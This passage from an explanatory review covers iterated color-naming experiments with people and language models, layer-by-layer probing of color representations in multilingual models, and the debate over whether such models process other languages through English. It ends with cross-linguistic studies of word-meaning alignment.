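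Imel, Culbertson and colleagues later found, in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (2025), that the human chains also became more efficient. They compared each chain's final system with 1,000 scrambled versions of it. In all but two of the color chains, the real system was more efficient than every scrambled one.

This was somewhat surprising, because nobody in the experiment had to communicate. The easiest language to learn has a single word for everything, so learning alone might have pushed the chains toward it. Something close to this happened in an earlier experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues, in which participants passed on names for 27 meanings. In a reanalysis, *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reports that 27 distinct names shrank to between two and five within ten generations. Many more survived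 when the experimenters removed duplicate names from each set of examples. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have some bias toward informative words even when they have nobody to inform, but they also say the design of the color experiment could be responsible.

### One chain with a language model

Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the people with four instruction-tuned models that had been among the best at naming English colors: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. A chain with six words went like this:

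1. The model received a list of 36 chips, each with one of the words "narp", "tovo", "feglu", "mib", "blim" and "zarn". Three numbers described each chip, and the prompt called them "features" without mentioning color. Because the starting names were random, similar colors often had different ones. In one list, the nearly identical blue-greens (0.00, 0.42, 0.49) and (0.00, 0.44, 0.46) were "mib" and "tovo".
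2. As a check, the researchers asked the model for the name of each chip on the list. In chains with up to six words, all four models got about 80 percent or more right.
3. The model then named all 330 chips, one at a time and in random order. Each prompt repeated the 36 examples and showed the model's ten latest answers.
4. The researchers took a random sample of 36 chips with their new names. This became the list for the next generation, which was the same model without the earlier exchanges.
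5. They repeated the process for up to 13 generations, stopping early if two generations in a row used one word for everything.

The starting lists for chains of two to six words came from the human experiment. The researchers added 14-word chains for comparison with English. The examples were available to both people and models throughout, but the people saw actual colors on a calibrated screen, and each generation was a different person. The ten latest answers were a crude substitute for human short-term memory. Without them, the models' systems collapsed into a single category more often.

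The sampling in the fourth step makes rare words easy to lose. A word that covers only five of the 330 chips will probably be missing from a random sample of 36, which leaves the next learner with no example of how to use it. A system with many small categories can last only if learners extend their words well beyond the examples they see.

### Where the chains ended

After about four generations, all four models had turned the random lists into systems close to the limit of efficiency, as the people had. The models' final systems differed in complexity.

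Gemini 2.0's systems covered roughly the range of complexity found in human languages and were more efficient than those of the human chains. Among the survey's languages, its four-word system was most similar to Mayoruna, and its 14-word system to Chiquitano, a language of Bolivia. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler systems, at the lower end of the human range. With 14 words (84 examples), most models produced simple systems immediately, and only Gemini sometimes passed the check on remembering its examples.

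That failure suggests that the three models may have been worse at using long lists of examples, rather than more inclined toward simple languages. Imel and Zaslavsky make a similar point, and note that many chains from all four models became more complex before they became simpler. Of the 20 chains they ran with four smaller models, 19 ended with one word for everything and one ended with two words. Success depended heavily on a model's general ability, so newer models may well do what only Gemini did here, but this experiment does not include any.

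### Whether the models recognized the colors

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models which name English colors well have a human-like bias toward efficiency and are not merely imitating their training data. Their main safeguards against imitation are the made-up words and the neutral label "features". The training data could not have taught a model to call a certain blue-green "mib". But a model could have recognized three numbers between 0 and 1 as amounts of red, green and blue, a format common in computer code, and then used what it had learned about colors.

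Two other results make this more likely. In the first, Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the English naming task with CIELAB coordinates, and the four best models produced noisy maps that fit English poorly, as GPT-4 had done for Marjieh and colleagues. They therefore used only red, green and blue values in the chains. But a model that only grouped similar sets of numbers should do at least as well with CIELAB, where numerical distance is closer to perceived difference. Running a chain with CIELAB coordinates would test this directly. If the categories were just as orderly and human-like, recognition of the familiar codes could hardly explain them.

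The second result comes from an extension to Shepard circles, which vary in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Gemini had difficulty when each circle appeared as a pair of numbers. The researchers explain that probably no online text connects such numbers with how the circles look, whereas color codes appear in many places. By the same reasoning, Gemini's success with disguised color codes depended partly on text about colors.

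Recognition alone would not determine how a model uses six new words, because English has more than six basic color terms. But the model could merge English categories, for example by using "mib" for everything it would call green or blue, and the result could easily resemble a language in the World Color Survey. The chains therefore rule out that the models copied names, but not that they reused familiar categories.

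### Whether compact categories are enough

A general preference for compact categories might also explain the results, without any bias toward efficiency. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, review evidence that even simple neural networks have this preference. A color category is convex if it includes every shade on the straight line between any two of its shades. In an earlier experiment, they generated many artificial systems of seven color categories in CIELAB, measured how convex each one was, and trained small networks on part of each system. The more convex the system, the more accurately the networks classified colors they had not seen. A slight preference can also grow stronger when networks learn from one another. In simulations with invented quantity words, similar to "most" or "at least three", initially random meanings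 became steadily more regular over 300 generations under many of the settings tried.

Compact color systems also tend to be efficient. Carlsson and colleagues' random but compact systems tended to be more efficient than human languages. A model that only extended each word to similar chips would therefore move toward the limit of efficiency even if it did not tend to balance complexity against accuracy.

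Imel and Zaslavsky have two replies. One is a rotation test, which Xu and colleagues had also used. The researchers shift all the categories sideways on the chart of chips, so each covers different hues but keeps its size and shape on the chart. If compactness alone explained the resemblance to human languages, the shifted systems would resemble them just as closely. The human chains fit the survey's languages significantly worse after a quarter, half or three-quarter turn. Gemini's systems also became less efficient and less like human languages when rotated. The results for the other three models were less conclusive, so compactness may account for most of what they did.

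Rotation shows that the position of the categories matters, but there are several possible reasons. The chips are unevenly spaced in color space, since the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. A learner that only groups close neighbors could therefore favor some positions over others. In *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) simulated learners that had no teacher and found that colors reflecting the limits of human perception were enough to produce a pattern much like that of the World Color Survey.

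The other, more direct reply comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the language model in the 14-word chains with a simple program. The program gave each chip the name of the nearest example, judged by red, green and blue values. Gemini did better than this program in efficiency and in similarity to human languages, while the leading open models matched human languages less well than the program did. Gemini must therefore have used something beyond closeness in those values, which may have been a bias toward efficiency or knowledge of how similar colors look. A program that found the nearest example in CIELAB would be a stricter test, because it would take into account how similar colors look without having a bias toward efficiency.

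The evidence for a bias beyond imitation thus comes mostly from Gemini, and the controls do not distinguish such a bias from knowledge of color. A preference for compact categories is easier to accept for all four models, but it does not determine whether green or green-or-blue becomes entrenched.

The Shepard circles are less familiar than colors, so knowledge from text should matter less. Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini four made-up words and images of 64 circles, with eight sizes and eight angles. In the four chains they present, the categories again became more compact over the generations, and they depended on both size and angle. They did not measure whether the categories also became more efficient. Imel and colleagues reanalyzed 12 human chains with the same kind of circles, and none ended with categories based on both size and angle. Eight ended with categories based only on angle,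 two with categories based only on size, and two lost all distinctions.

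## Color and concepts inside multilingual models

When GPT-4 names the same color codes in Vietnamese and in English, researchers can't tell from its answers whether the two prompts lead to different representations of the colors or only to different words. To find out, they have to examine the layers between the prompt and the answer, which they can do only with open models, whose weights are public. One study has measured how such models arrange colors in several languages at every layer. Many others have examined whether models process other languages through English. These did not test color categories, but their competing conclusions have different implications for how models represent words such as "siniy" and "xanh".

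### Six models, layer by layer

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 learned only from text. Google's PaliGemma 2 also learned from images. The colors came from three sources:

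- A color-naming study supplied 8,521 descriptions in ten languages. Most were plain, such as "dark green".
- A website where users invent names for colors supplied 21,364 descriptions in six languages. Many were figurative, such as "garden's darkest night".
- The third set was 122 Munsell chips.

The website does not record languages, so the researchers used a language-identification program and GPT-4o to sort its color names by language. Some names can't be sorted reliably because words like "beige" belong to several languages. The naming study includes only 200 Russian descriptions and no Vietnamese ones.

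Each model received one description at a time, with no question or task. At each layer, the researchers averaged the representations of the description's tokens. At the first layer, numbered 0, each token has the same embedding in every text, because the model has not yet combined it with its neighbors.

To measure how well a model's representations fit perception, they then compared the similarities among the representations with the distances among the colors in CIELAB. To measure agreement between languages, they took colors that people had described in two languages and compared the similarities among the descriptions in one language with those in the other.

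### How kernel alignment works

Both comparisons use kernel alignment. A kernel is a table of the similarities between every item in a set and every other. Kernel alignment checks whether two such tables have the same pattern, so that the pairs with high similarity in one also have high similarity in the other. Loyola and colleagues turned each distance *d* into a similarity *k*:

k(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

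Here σ is the median distance between the items, which allows for the different units of the two spaces. They next centered each table. From every entry, they subtracted the average of its row and the average of its column, and then added the average of the whole table. This removes differences in the overall level of similarity. If *A* and *B* are the two centered tables, the score is:

alignment = Σ A(i, j) × B(i, j) / √(Σ A(i, j)² × Σ B(i, j)²)

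The sums run over all entries. Identical patterns score 1, and unrelated patterns in a large set score close to 0.

The invented colors mip, tav and zon, used earlier to explain Kendall's τ, show how the two measures differ:

| | mip and tav | tav and zon | mip and zon | Kendall's τ | Kernel alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10 | 30 | 38 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.91 |
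| Model B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −1 | 0.33 |

Kernel alignment accounts for the sizes of the distances, so it gives Models A and B almost the same score. Model C puts the pairs in exactly the wrong order but still scores 0.33, because the table includes each item's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With three items, these entries make up a third of the table. Small sets therefore get higher scores than large ones, even when the underlying match is no better.

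### Weak fit to perception, strongest near the input

These are the main results. The CIELAB fit scores come from up to 1,000 English descriptions in the naming study, and the paper's tables do not include them for PaliGemma 2.

| Model | Fit to CIELAB, highest (layer) | Fit, last layer | Agreement between languages, layer 0 | Agreement, middle layer | Agreement, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
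| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 (1) | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 (1) | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 (0) | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 (0) | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 (0) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | | | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The fit to CIELAB is weak everywhere and falls by 56 to 88 percent from its peak to the last layer. Agreement between languages is higher, at 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the output. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn an arrangement of colors that is partly universal across languages but not strongly perceptual. They attribute the decline to the last layers' role in predicting the next word, since what follows "dark green" in a text depends little on which colors look like dark green.

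The paper's tables mostly don't match its summary, which says that the fit to CIELAB peaks in intermediate layers. In three of the five models the best fit is at layer 0, before any processing, and in the other two it is at layer 1. When the researchers drew random sets of 122 descriptions, only the larger Gemma 2 had an average peak clearly later than layer 1. Its average was layer 4.4, but its peak varied widely from one set to the next.

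A fit at layer 0 may come more from the people who wrote the descriptions than from the model. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged embeddings are similar, and the colors they describe are usually similar too. Even random word embeddings would therefore produce some fit. Similarly, if English speakers call two shades "green" and French speakers call both "vert", the English and French tables will agree about that pair even if the model has no connection between the two words. High agreement at the input could therefore mean mainly that speakers of these languages group colors in similar ways. A control with random word embeddings would show how much of each score comes from the speakers' word choices.

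Using fewer colors also raises the scores. Cutting the English set to 122 descriptions made the scores at the last layer 1.8 to 3.3 times as high. In the naming study, eight of the ten languages have only 159 to 406 distinct colors, so most pairs of languages can share a few hundred at most, which raises their agreement scores. But even with 122 descriptions, the highest fit to CIELAB was only 0.20 to 0.26. The gap between the two measures is probably real, though smaller than the difference in raw scores.

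In the larger Gemma 2, agreement across languages drops to 0.13 halfway through the model and then recovers to 0.47. PaliGemma 2 has the lowest agreement at the input and fairly low agreement at the output, so training on images did not make its arrangement more uniform across languages.

### Basic color terms and color tasks

The fit depends strongly on the kind of description. Loyola and colleagues divided the English descriptions into those that contain a basic color term, such as "bright red", and those that don't, such as "dull teal". They put the advantage of basic terms at three to four times the peak score, and their table supports the upper end of that range:

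| Model | Highest fit with a basic term | Highest fit without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.07 |

They suggest that perceptual structure emerges mainly when a description names a standard category, though shared words could produce the same difference. Descriptions with basic terms draw on about a dozen words, so many of them share words, while descriptions like "dull teal" and "shark skin" rarely do. With basic terms, every model's score peaked at layer 0 or 1, as would be expected if shared words were the cause. The figures for the smaller Gemma 2 also come from only 27 descriptions of each kind.

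To test whether the arrangement of colors has practical consequences, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read properties of a color from each layer. One task was to tell warm colors from cool ones. Accuracy was 96.7 percent at layer 6 of Mistral, 95.0 percent at layer 4 of Llama, and 90.8 percent at layer 2 of Qwen. A model can evidently contain clear information about warm and cool colors even though its overall arrangement fits CIELAB poorly.

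The evidence that perceptual fit predicts performance is weak. The paper says that accuracy is highest exactly where the fit to CIELAB peaks, but in its tables the fit peaks at layer 0 for all three of these models. The researchers calculated 120 correlations between measures of perceptual fit and accuracy on the tasks, and 15 of them (12.5 percent) were statistically significant. About six would be significant by chance if there were no relationship. The correlation they highlight, 0.70 for Llama on the website's color names, has a *p*-value of 0.035, which corresponds to a sample of only about nine layers.

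Effective rank, which measures how many independent dimensions a layer's representations use, correlated more closely with the scores. Its correlations with the measures of fit and agreement ranged from 0.76 to nearly 1, and Loyola and colleagues suggest that late layers lose color structure because they compress their representations. But two quantities that both decline from the first layers to the last will correlate whether or not one causes the other. To test whether compression causes the loss, researchers would have to change a layer's effective rank and see whether its color structure changes too.

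Like the earlier comparisons of distances, these measurements don't locate the boundaries between categories. The paper also averages its scores over all pairs of languages, so it has no separate result for the Russian blues.

### Reading intermediate layers as words

Research on English as an internal language relies heavily on a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally chooses its next token after the last layer. It multiplies the last representation, *h*, by a table of numbers, *U*, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. Every token gets a score, or logit, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

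probabilities = softmax(U × h)

The logit lens applies this calculation to the representation at an earlier layer, which gives the word the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to Meta's Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. In one task, a prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word "fleur" (flower). The last layer produced the correct Chinese word. At intermediate layers, the most likely word was the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

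The pattern held across three sizes of Llama 2. In the largest, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English dominated layers 41 to 70, and Chinese the last ten. Results for German, French and Russian were similar. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese appeared as early as English. This may be because the researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Only 13 percent of their Russian words were single tokens, and the English stage was more pronounced in Russian.

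Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts instead of words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model saw so much English. On this account, the model does not translate everything into English and back. They found that, until layer 70 of the largest model, only a small part of each representation bears on the choice of the next word. The logit lens does not show the rest, which could contain information about the context or the target language.

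### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They consider whether models work in a space centered on English or another dominant training language, a space independent of any language, or a separate space for each language. Earlier tests had asked for a single word, so Schut and colleagues had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin and used the logit lens on every word.

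When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English at intermediate layers, while grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. Across 720 sentences per model, nouns and verbs often appeared in English at these layers. For Mandarin, where no word is spelled the same as in English, this happened with 71 percent of words in Gemma 2, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 and 41 percent in Aya 23, which had the widest range of training languages of the four.

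They then intervened in the models with steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's representations of two kinds of text, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate. Adding it to the representations during writing pushes the output toward the first topic:

new h = h + γ × (h for love − h for hate)

The number γ sets the strength of the push. Vectors made from English sentences steered the models best, working better than vectors made from another language even when the models were writing in that language. Schut and colleagues reason that if concepts were independent of language, vectors from every language should work equally well.

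This argument assumes that the vectors are equally good estimates of the concept. Models process English more accurately than Dutch or Mandarin, so an English vector may simply contain less noise. One of their own results also suggests that languages share concepts inside the model. When they blended a model's representations of the same question about a capital city in two languages, the answer usually stayed correct and only its language changed, most often to English.

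### The case for language-neutral concepts

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tests whether a model has language-neutral concepts. During a translation task, the researchers replaced the model's representation of a word with the average of its representations of the same concept in several languages. If each language had its own version of the concept, the versions should have interfered with one another, but translation improved. Schut and colleagues reply that a model may contain a neutral version of a concept without using it when it writes freely.

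In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that different languages share. They examined 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with at most 9 billion parameters. They defined a neuron as a single row or column in a model's tables of numbers, and counted it as related to a language if switching it off noticeably changed the model's processing of that language. The neurons related to all six test languages (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German) made up roughly 0.3 percent of each model.

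Newer versions of the same model had more of these shared neurons relative to exclusive ones, a category that by Chen and colleagues' formula includes even a neuron that serves five of the six languages. This change closely followed improvements in multilingual performance. The effect of switching off a shared neuron, compared with an exclusive one, also tended to grow. The measurements support the conclusion that newer models rely more on components shared across languages. Chen and colleagues go further and see the emergence of thought that does not depend on any language, but a neuron that matters in all six languages might handle something as basic as punctuation.

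*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes the opposite trend for size, with larger models using the shared space less because they have room for more language-specific neurons. Both trends could be true, since Chen and colleagues compared models of similar size from different generations.

### Llama 2 and BLOOM

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominates the training data, it should dominate them less in a model with more balanced data. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, compared Llama 2 with BLOOM, an open model whose training data was only 31.3 percent English. They asked each model factual questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, in whichever of the study's 17 languages that model covered. At each layer, they used the logit lens to find the ten most likely words and identified the language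 of each.

When asked questions in Chinese, Llama 2 produced mostly English in its middle and upper layers, while BLOOM produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in the same layers. Within each model, the mixture changed little with the language of the question. Wang and colleagues conclude that both models store facts in a space that is largely independent of the input language and need not match any one language.

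They also compared the representations directly. In the early layers, even unrelated questions in two languages had similar representations, probably because all the questions ended with the same words, but these diverged around layer 9. Questions about the same relation, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, diverged from layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. The same question in two languages remained similar until layer 28 in Llama 2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, where each model switched to the language of its answer.

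Mistakes often arose at this switch. When the question about Canada was in Chinese, the intermediate layers of Llama 2 gave "Ottawa" in English, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Replacing the last layers with a simple linear calculation fitted to correct answers raised average accuracy from 71 to 76 percent in Llama 2 and from 43 to 52 percent in BLOOM. A model can therefore have the right content in its middle layers and lose it when converting it into the output language.

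The comparison has two weaknesses. The Llama 2 model had 7 billion parameters and the BLOOM model had 560 million, so the difference may come partly from size. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM, so some of BLOOM's mixture of languages could be noise.

The mix of training languages evidently affects which language a model uses internally, whichever account of the middle layers is right. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) used the logit lens on questions about geography and culture. In LLM-jp-3, a model trained on Japanese and English, the dominant internal language was usually Japanese when the questions were in Japanese, and more often English when they were in English. In Qwen 2.5 it was English even for Japanese questions. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English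 Languages* (2026) found that Qwen 3 shifted toward English words at an earlier layer than two models with extra Japanese training.

These results seem to conflict with those for color, but the two teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared whole representations of the same question in two languages, taken when a model was about to answer, and found that they were most alike in the middle layers. Loyola and colleagues compared the arrangement of many descriptions and found that agreement about colors was highest at the input and sometimes very low in the middle. Their model read the descriptions without a task, so it didn't need to work out which color each one meant.

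### Different methods, different internal languages

The choice of method affects the answer even for the same model and text. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same representations in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Besides the logit lens, they used the tuned lens, which first converts an intermediate representation into the form the last layer normally has. The third method doesn't use vocabulary. It identifies the language whose usual region of the model's internal space contains the representation.

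The logit lens found much more English than the other two methods. In Llama 3.1, it showed a strong English presence in layers where the region-based method already favored the language of the prompt. The tuned lens also favored that language, but it is biased toward the language of the answer. It learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to turn an English intermediate stage into the answer's language, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. Nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one, so Bayazit and colleagues could show that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

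They also followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 through its training. By the region-based method, the model kept languages well apart in nearly all layers from the earliest checkpoint onward. With the logit lens, they found a moderate and slowly growing preference for languages other than the one in the prompt. Instruction tuning made little difference to the apparent internal language of the models they compared, although this tuning is often less multilingual than the earlier training.

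A more direct approach is to change a representation and observe the effect. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one run into another. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but poorly in another, then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time.

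In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, copying the state from one translation run into another had little effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, copying a state from a run with English as its target switched the output to English in 68 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the language pair. This happened whether the state came from the same sentence or a different one, so the switch did not depend on the sentence's meaning. Meaning began to transfer at layer 17, where a state from the same sentence improved the translation and one from a different sentence made it worse. Specific languages other than English emerged later, around layer 24, and copying a state rarely switched the output between close relatives, with only 8 percent of outputs switching between Ukrainian and Russian. Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 went through the same stages in the same order, but at different depths.

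This order is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model first translates the meaning of a prompt into English. At the position Qian and Scherrer studied, English comes before the meaning and is the same for every sentence, so it looks more like a default output language. If a model combines a language-neutral concept with such a default, the logit lens will show an English word even though the concept is not English. That would explain much of the logit lens evidence, though it is an inference from their results. They caution that the meaning may already be present elsewhere, since they changed only the last position in the prompt.

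### What this implies for "siniy" and "xanh"

None of these studies of English as an internal language tested color categories. Wendler and colleagues selected words with one clear English translation, and most of the other experiments used facts or sentences with matching versions in every language. "Xanh" has no such translation because it covers both "green" and "blue". Wendler and colleagues recommended studying words that cover two concepts in one language, but nobody appears to have done this for color inside a multilingual model. The expectations below are therefore inferences from the three possibilities that Schut and colleagues describe.

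| Middle layers | Russian "siniy" and "goluboy" | Vietnamese "xanh" |
|---|---|---|
| Centered on English | The model represents both as kinds of blue and separates them by lightness when it chooses the Russian word | The model represents a shade as green or as blue and merges the two when it produces "xanh" |
| Independent of language | The model represents a shade in the same way for every prompt and applies the Russian boundary near the output | The model represents a shade in the same way for every prompt and applies the wide Vietnamese category near the output |
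| Specific to each language | Dark and light blue are further apart with a Russian prompt than with an English one | Green and blue are closer together with a Vietnamese prompt than with an English one |

All three allow a model to name colors correctly. GPT-4 used "xanh" for about as many chips as Vietnamese speakers did, but it could have distinguished green from blue internally and merged them only when producing the word. Its success with the two Russian blues is equally ambiguous. Claude gives the same color code for "blue", "bleu" and Greek "ble", which fits either of the first two rows, since both allow one concept to serve several languages.

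The first two rows are difficult to tell apart when the prompt specifies a shade, but they differ more when it contains only the color word. Suppose a Vietnamese story mentions a xanh shirt without saying whether it is green or blue. A model centered on English would have to lean toward one color or represent the shirt as possibly either. A model with language-neutral concepts could use a single concept that covers both colors. The logit lens might still show "green" and "blue" at intermediate layers in both models, because English has no common word for the wider category.

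Averaging a word's representations across languages, as in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, might also have a different effect for color. The average of "flower" and its translations still represents flowers. But averaging "green" and French "vert" with Vietnamese "xanh", which also covers blue, could give a representation closer to blue than that of "green" alone. If averaging made translations of such color words worse while improving those of words like "flower", that would be evidence that the model had kept the Vietnamese category distinct.

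Activation patching could test the possibilities more directly. A researcher could give a model the code of a clearly blue chip in a Vietnamese prompt, copy the state from a middle layer into an English prompt that asks for a color name, and repeat this for many blue and green chips. If the English answers were correct, the copied states would still have distinguished green from blue. If the model often answered "green" for blue chips, the Vietnamese category would already have shaped the representation by that layer. The reverse test, from English into Vietnamese, would be uninformative because "xanh" is the right answer for both blue and green chips.

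## Natural kinds, actions and social concepts across languages

Color may be unusual because its shades are continuous, whereas few things fall between a dog and a cat. One might expect every language to have a word with much the same meaning for each animal. If languages vary mainly in their color words, the language of a prompt should matter less when a model generalizes about animals or tools. Researchers have tested whether ordinary words match in meaning by comparing hundreds of them across dozens of languages.

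### Arms, bottles and anger

Languages divide other domains differently too. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of Russian "ruka", which covers both the arm and the hand. It calls this colexification, the use of one word for two concepts that another language may keep apart. "Ruka" affects projection in the same way as "xanh". Someone who has seen a rash only on hands and concludes that it affects the ruka has also made a prediction about arms.

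Languages also differ in how they name everyday objects. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) cites work by the psychologist Barbara Malt that found large differences in how languages label containers.

Some differences concern a word's associations more than the things it applies to. English "anger" is close in meaning to "wrath" and "rage", but according to *Beyond English*, its counterparts are closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and to pride in the Austronesian languages. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* mentions that words for the rose suggest romance in some languages but not in others. Two such words can apply to exactly the same flowers and still occur in different kinds of sentences. Goodman's theory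 depends on which things a word applies to. The large studies of text measure the kinds of sentences it occurs in, so a low similarity score does not necessarily mean that two words apply to different things.

### Numbers align better than natural kinds

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared the words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They took the words from a database of languages of northern Eurasia and the embeddings from each language's edition of Wikipedia.

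Their measure of alignment compares a word's neighbors in two languages. For English "beautiful" and French "beau", the procedure is:

1. Find the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in the English embeddings, among those with a known French translation. The closest are "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51).
2. Translate these words into French and look up how close each translation is to "beau". The figures for the first three are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.
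3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of similarities.
4. Do the same starting from the neighbors of "beau", and average the two correlations.

A uniform drop in similarity would not lower the score, because a correlation depends only on whether the two lists rise and fall together. "Beautiful" and "beau" align poorly because their neighbors differ. Several of the closest neighbors of "beau" are words for relatives, such as "frère" (brother) and "père" (father), probably because French uses "beau-frère" for a brother-in-law and "beau-père" for a father-in-law.

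Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. Words for natural kinds, common actions and household objects generally scored lower: 0.37 for "dog", 0.28 for "water", 0.14 for "move", and 0.12 for both "feather" and "branch". Even when Thompson and colleagues compared embeddings from two collections of English text, the average score was only 0.53, so 0.37 for "dog" is fairly high.

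Natural kinds ranked both high and low among the study's 21 domains. Animals ranked fifth, while plants and farming ranked near the bottom, along with motion, basic actions and the house. Sense perception, the chapter that includes color words in the underlying dictionary series, ranked sixth. By this measure, color does not belong to an especially variable part of the vocabulary, though the chapter also contains words for sounds, smells and tastes.

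Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores for numbers to their internal structure. Once a community counts in tens, the relation between its words for five and ten is fixed, whatever the words are. The exceptions fit this explanation. Numbers from 50 upward aligned less well between languages that build them differently, such as English, where "eighty" is eight tens, and French, where "quatre-vingts" is four twenties. Hungarian "hét" was an outlier because it means both "seven" and "week". In its first sense it applies to exactly the same collections as "seven", so its low score reflects its second meaning.

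No such system keeps words for natural kinds aligned across languages, and societies differ in what they do with those kinds. Word meanings aligned more closely between languages whose speakers' societies were more similar on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as marriage customs and ways of obtaining food. This held after the researchers controlled for geography and shared ancestry. Societies with similar ways of obtaining food tended to have more closely aligned words for animals (a correlation of 0.29) and for food and drink (0.30). This broadly fits Goodman's view that a category's standing depends on how a community has used it. But a Wikipedia edition also reflects which topics its editors care about, and two farming societies may write similar articles about goats without their words for goats being closer in meaning. The ranking of domains was much the same when the researchers used film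 subtitles.

The measure captures something real about meaning, but it is too noisy to trust for a single word. It correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch words were to their English translations, and at 0.29 with ratings for 192 Japanese words. Another test used the names that speakers of six languages gave to 750 pictures. Every Spanish speaker called a clothes hanger "percha", while 77 percent of English speakers said "hanger" and only 33 percent of Italian speakers gave the most common Italian answer, "appendino". Meanings with larger differences in agreement between languages tended to have lower alignment.

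### Concrete words and distant topics

Lewis and colleagues compared 35 languages by measuring the distances between words throughout the vocabulary, instead of looking at each word's closest neighbors. They then checked whether the same pairs of words were close or far apart in two languages. They used Wikipedia and 38,500 English essays written in response to a fixed set of 28 questions on the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Because all the essays were in English, faulty translations could not produce the differences between groups of writers.

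Distances between words were more similar across languages within clusters of related words than between clusters. In most languages, for example, "earth" is close to "sun", but the distance between words for astronomy and words for religion varies. The difference was small in absolute terms, with correlations between languages averaging 0.058 higher within clusters in the essays and 0.038 higher in Wikipedia. We would therefore expect more agreement about ordinary inductions than about metaphors, because a generalization from some birds to other birds stays within a cluster, while an analogy between birds and governments crosses clusters.

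Essays by speakers of the same first language also resembled one another more than they resembled other essays, and the difference was larger among essays with low marks. Lewis and colleagues call this trace of the first language a semantic accent. Part of the effect could come from experiences that writers from the same country share and might mention in their answers.

Thompson and colleagues found no relation between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns across languages, but Lewis and colleagues later found that concrete words vary less. Lewis and colleagues think the results differ because they used a much larger random sample of words and looked beyond the nearest neighbors. Their correlation between concreteness and agreement is high, at 0.82 for Wikipedia, but they calculated it from the averages of ten large groups of words. Averaging removes the variation among individual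 words, so concreteness could still poorly predict how well any one word aligns.

### Eighty-one languages in two models

Both of those studies trained a separate program for each language. A multilingual model represents all its languages at once, which makes it closer to GPT-4 or Claude. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), the broadest test of this kind, examined 196 basic concepts in 81 languages using mBERT and XLM-R-large, two older models that turn text into embeddings.

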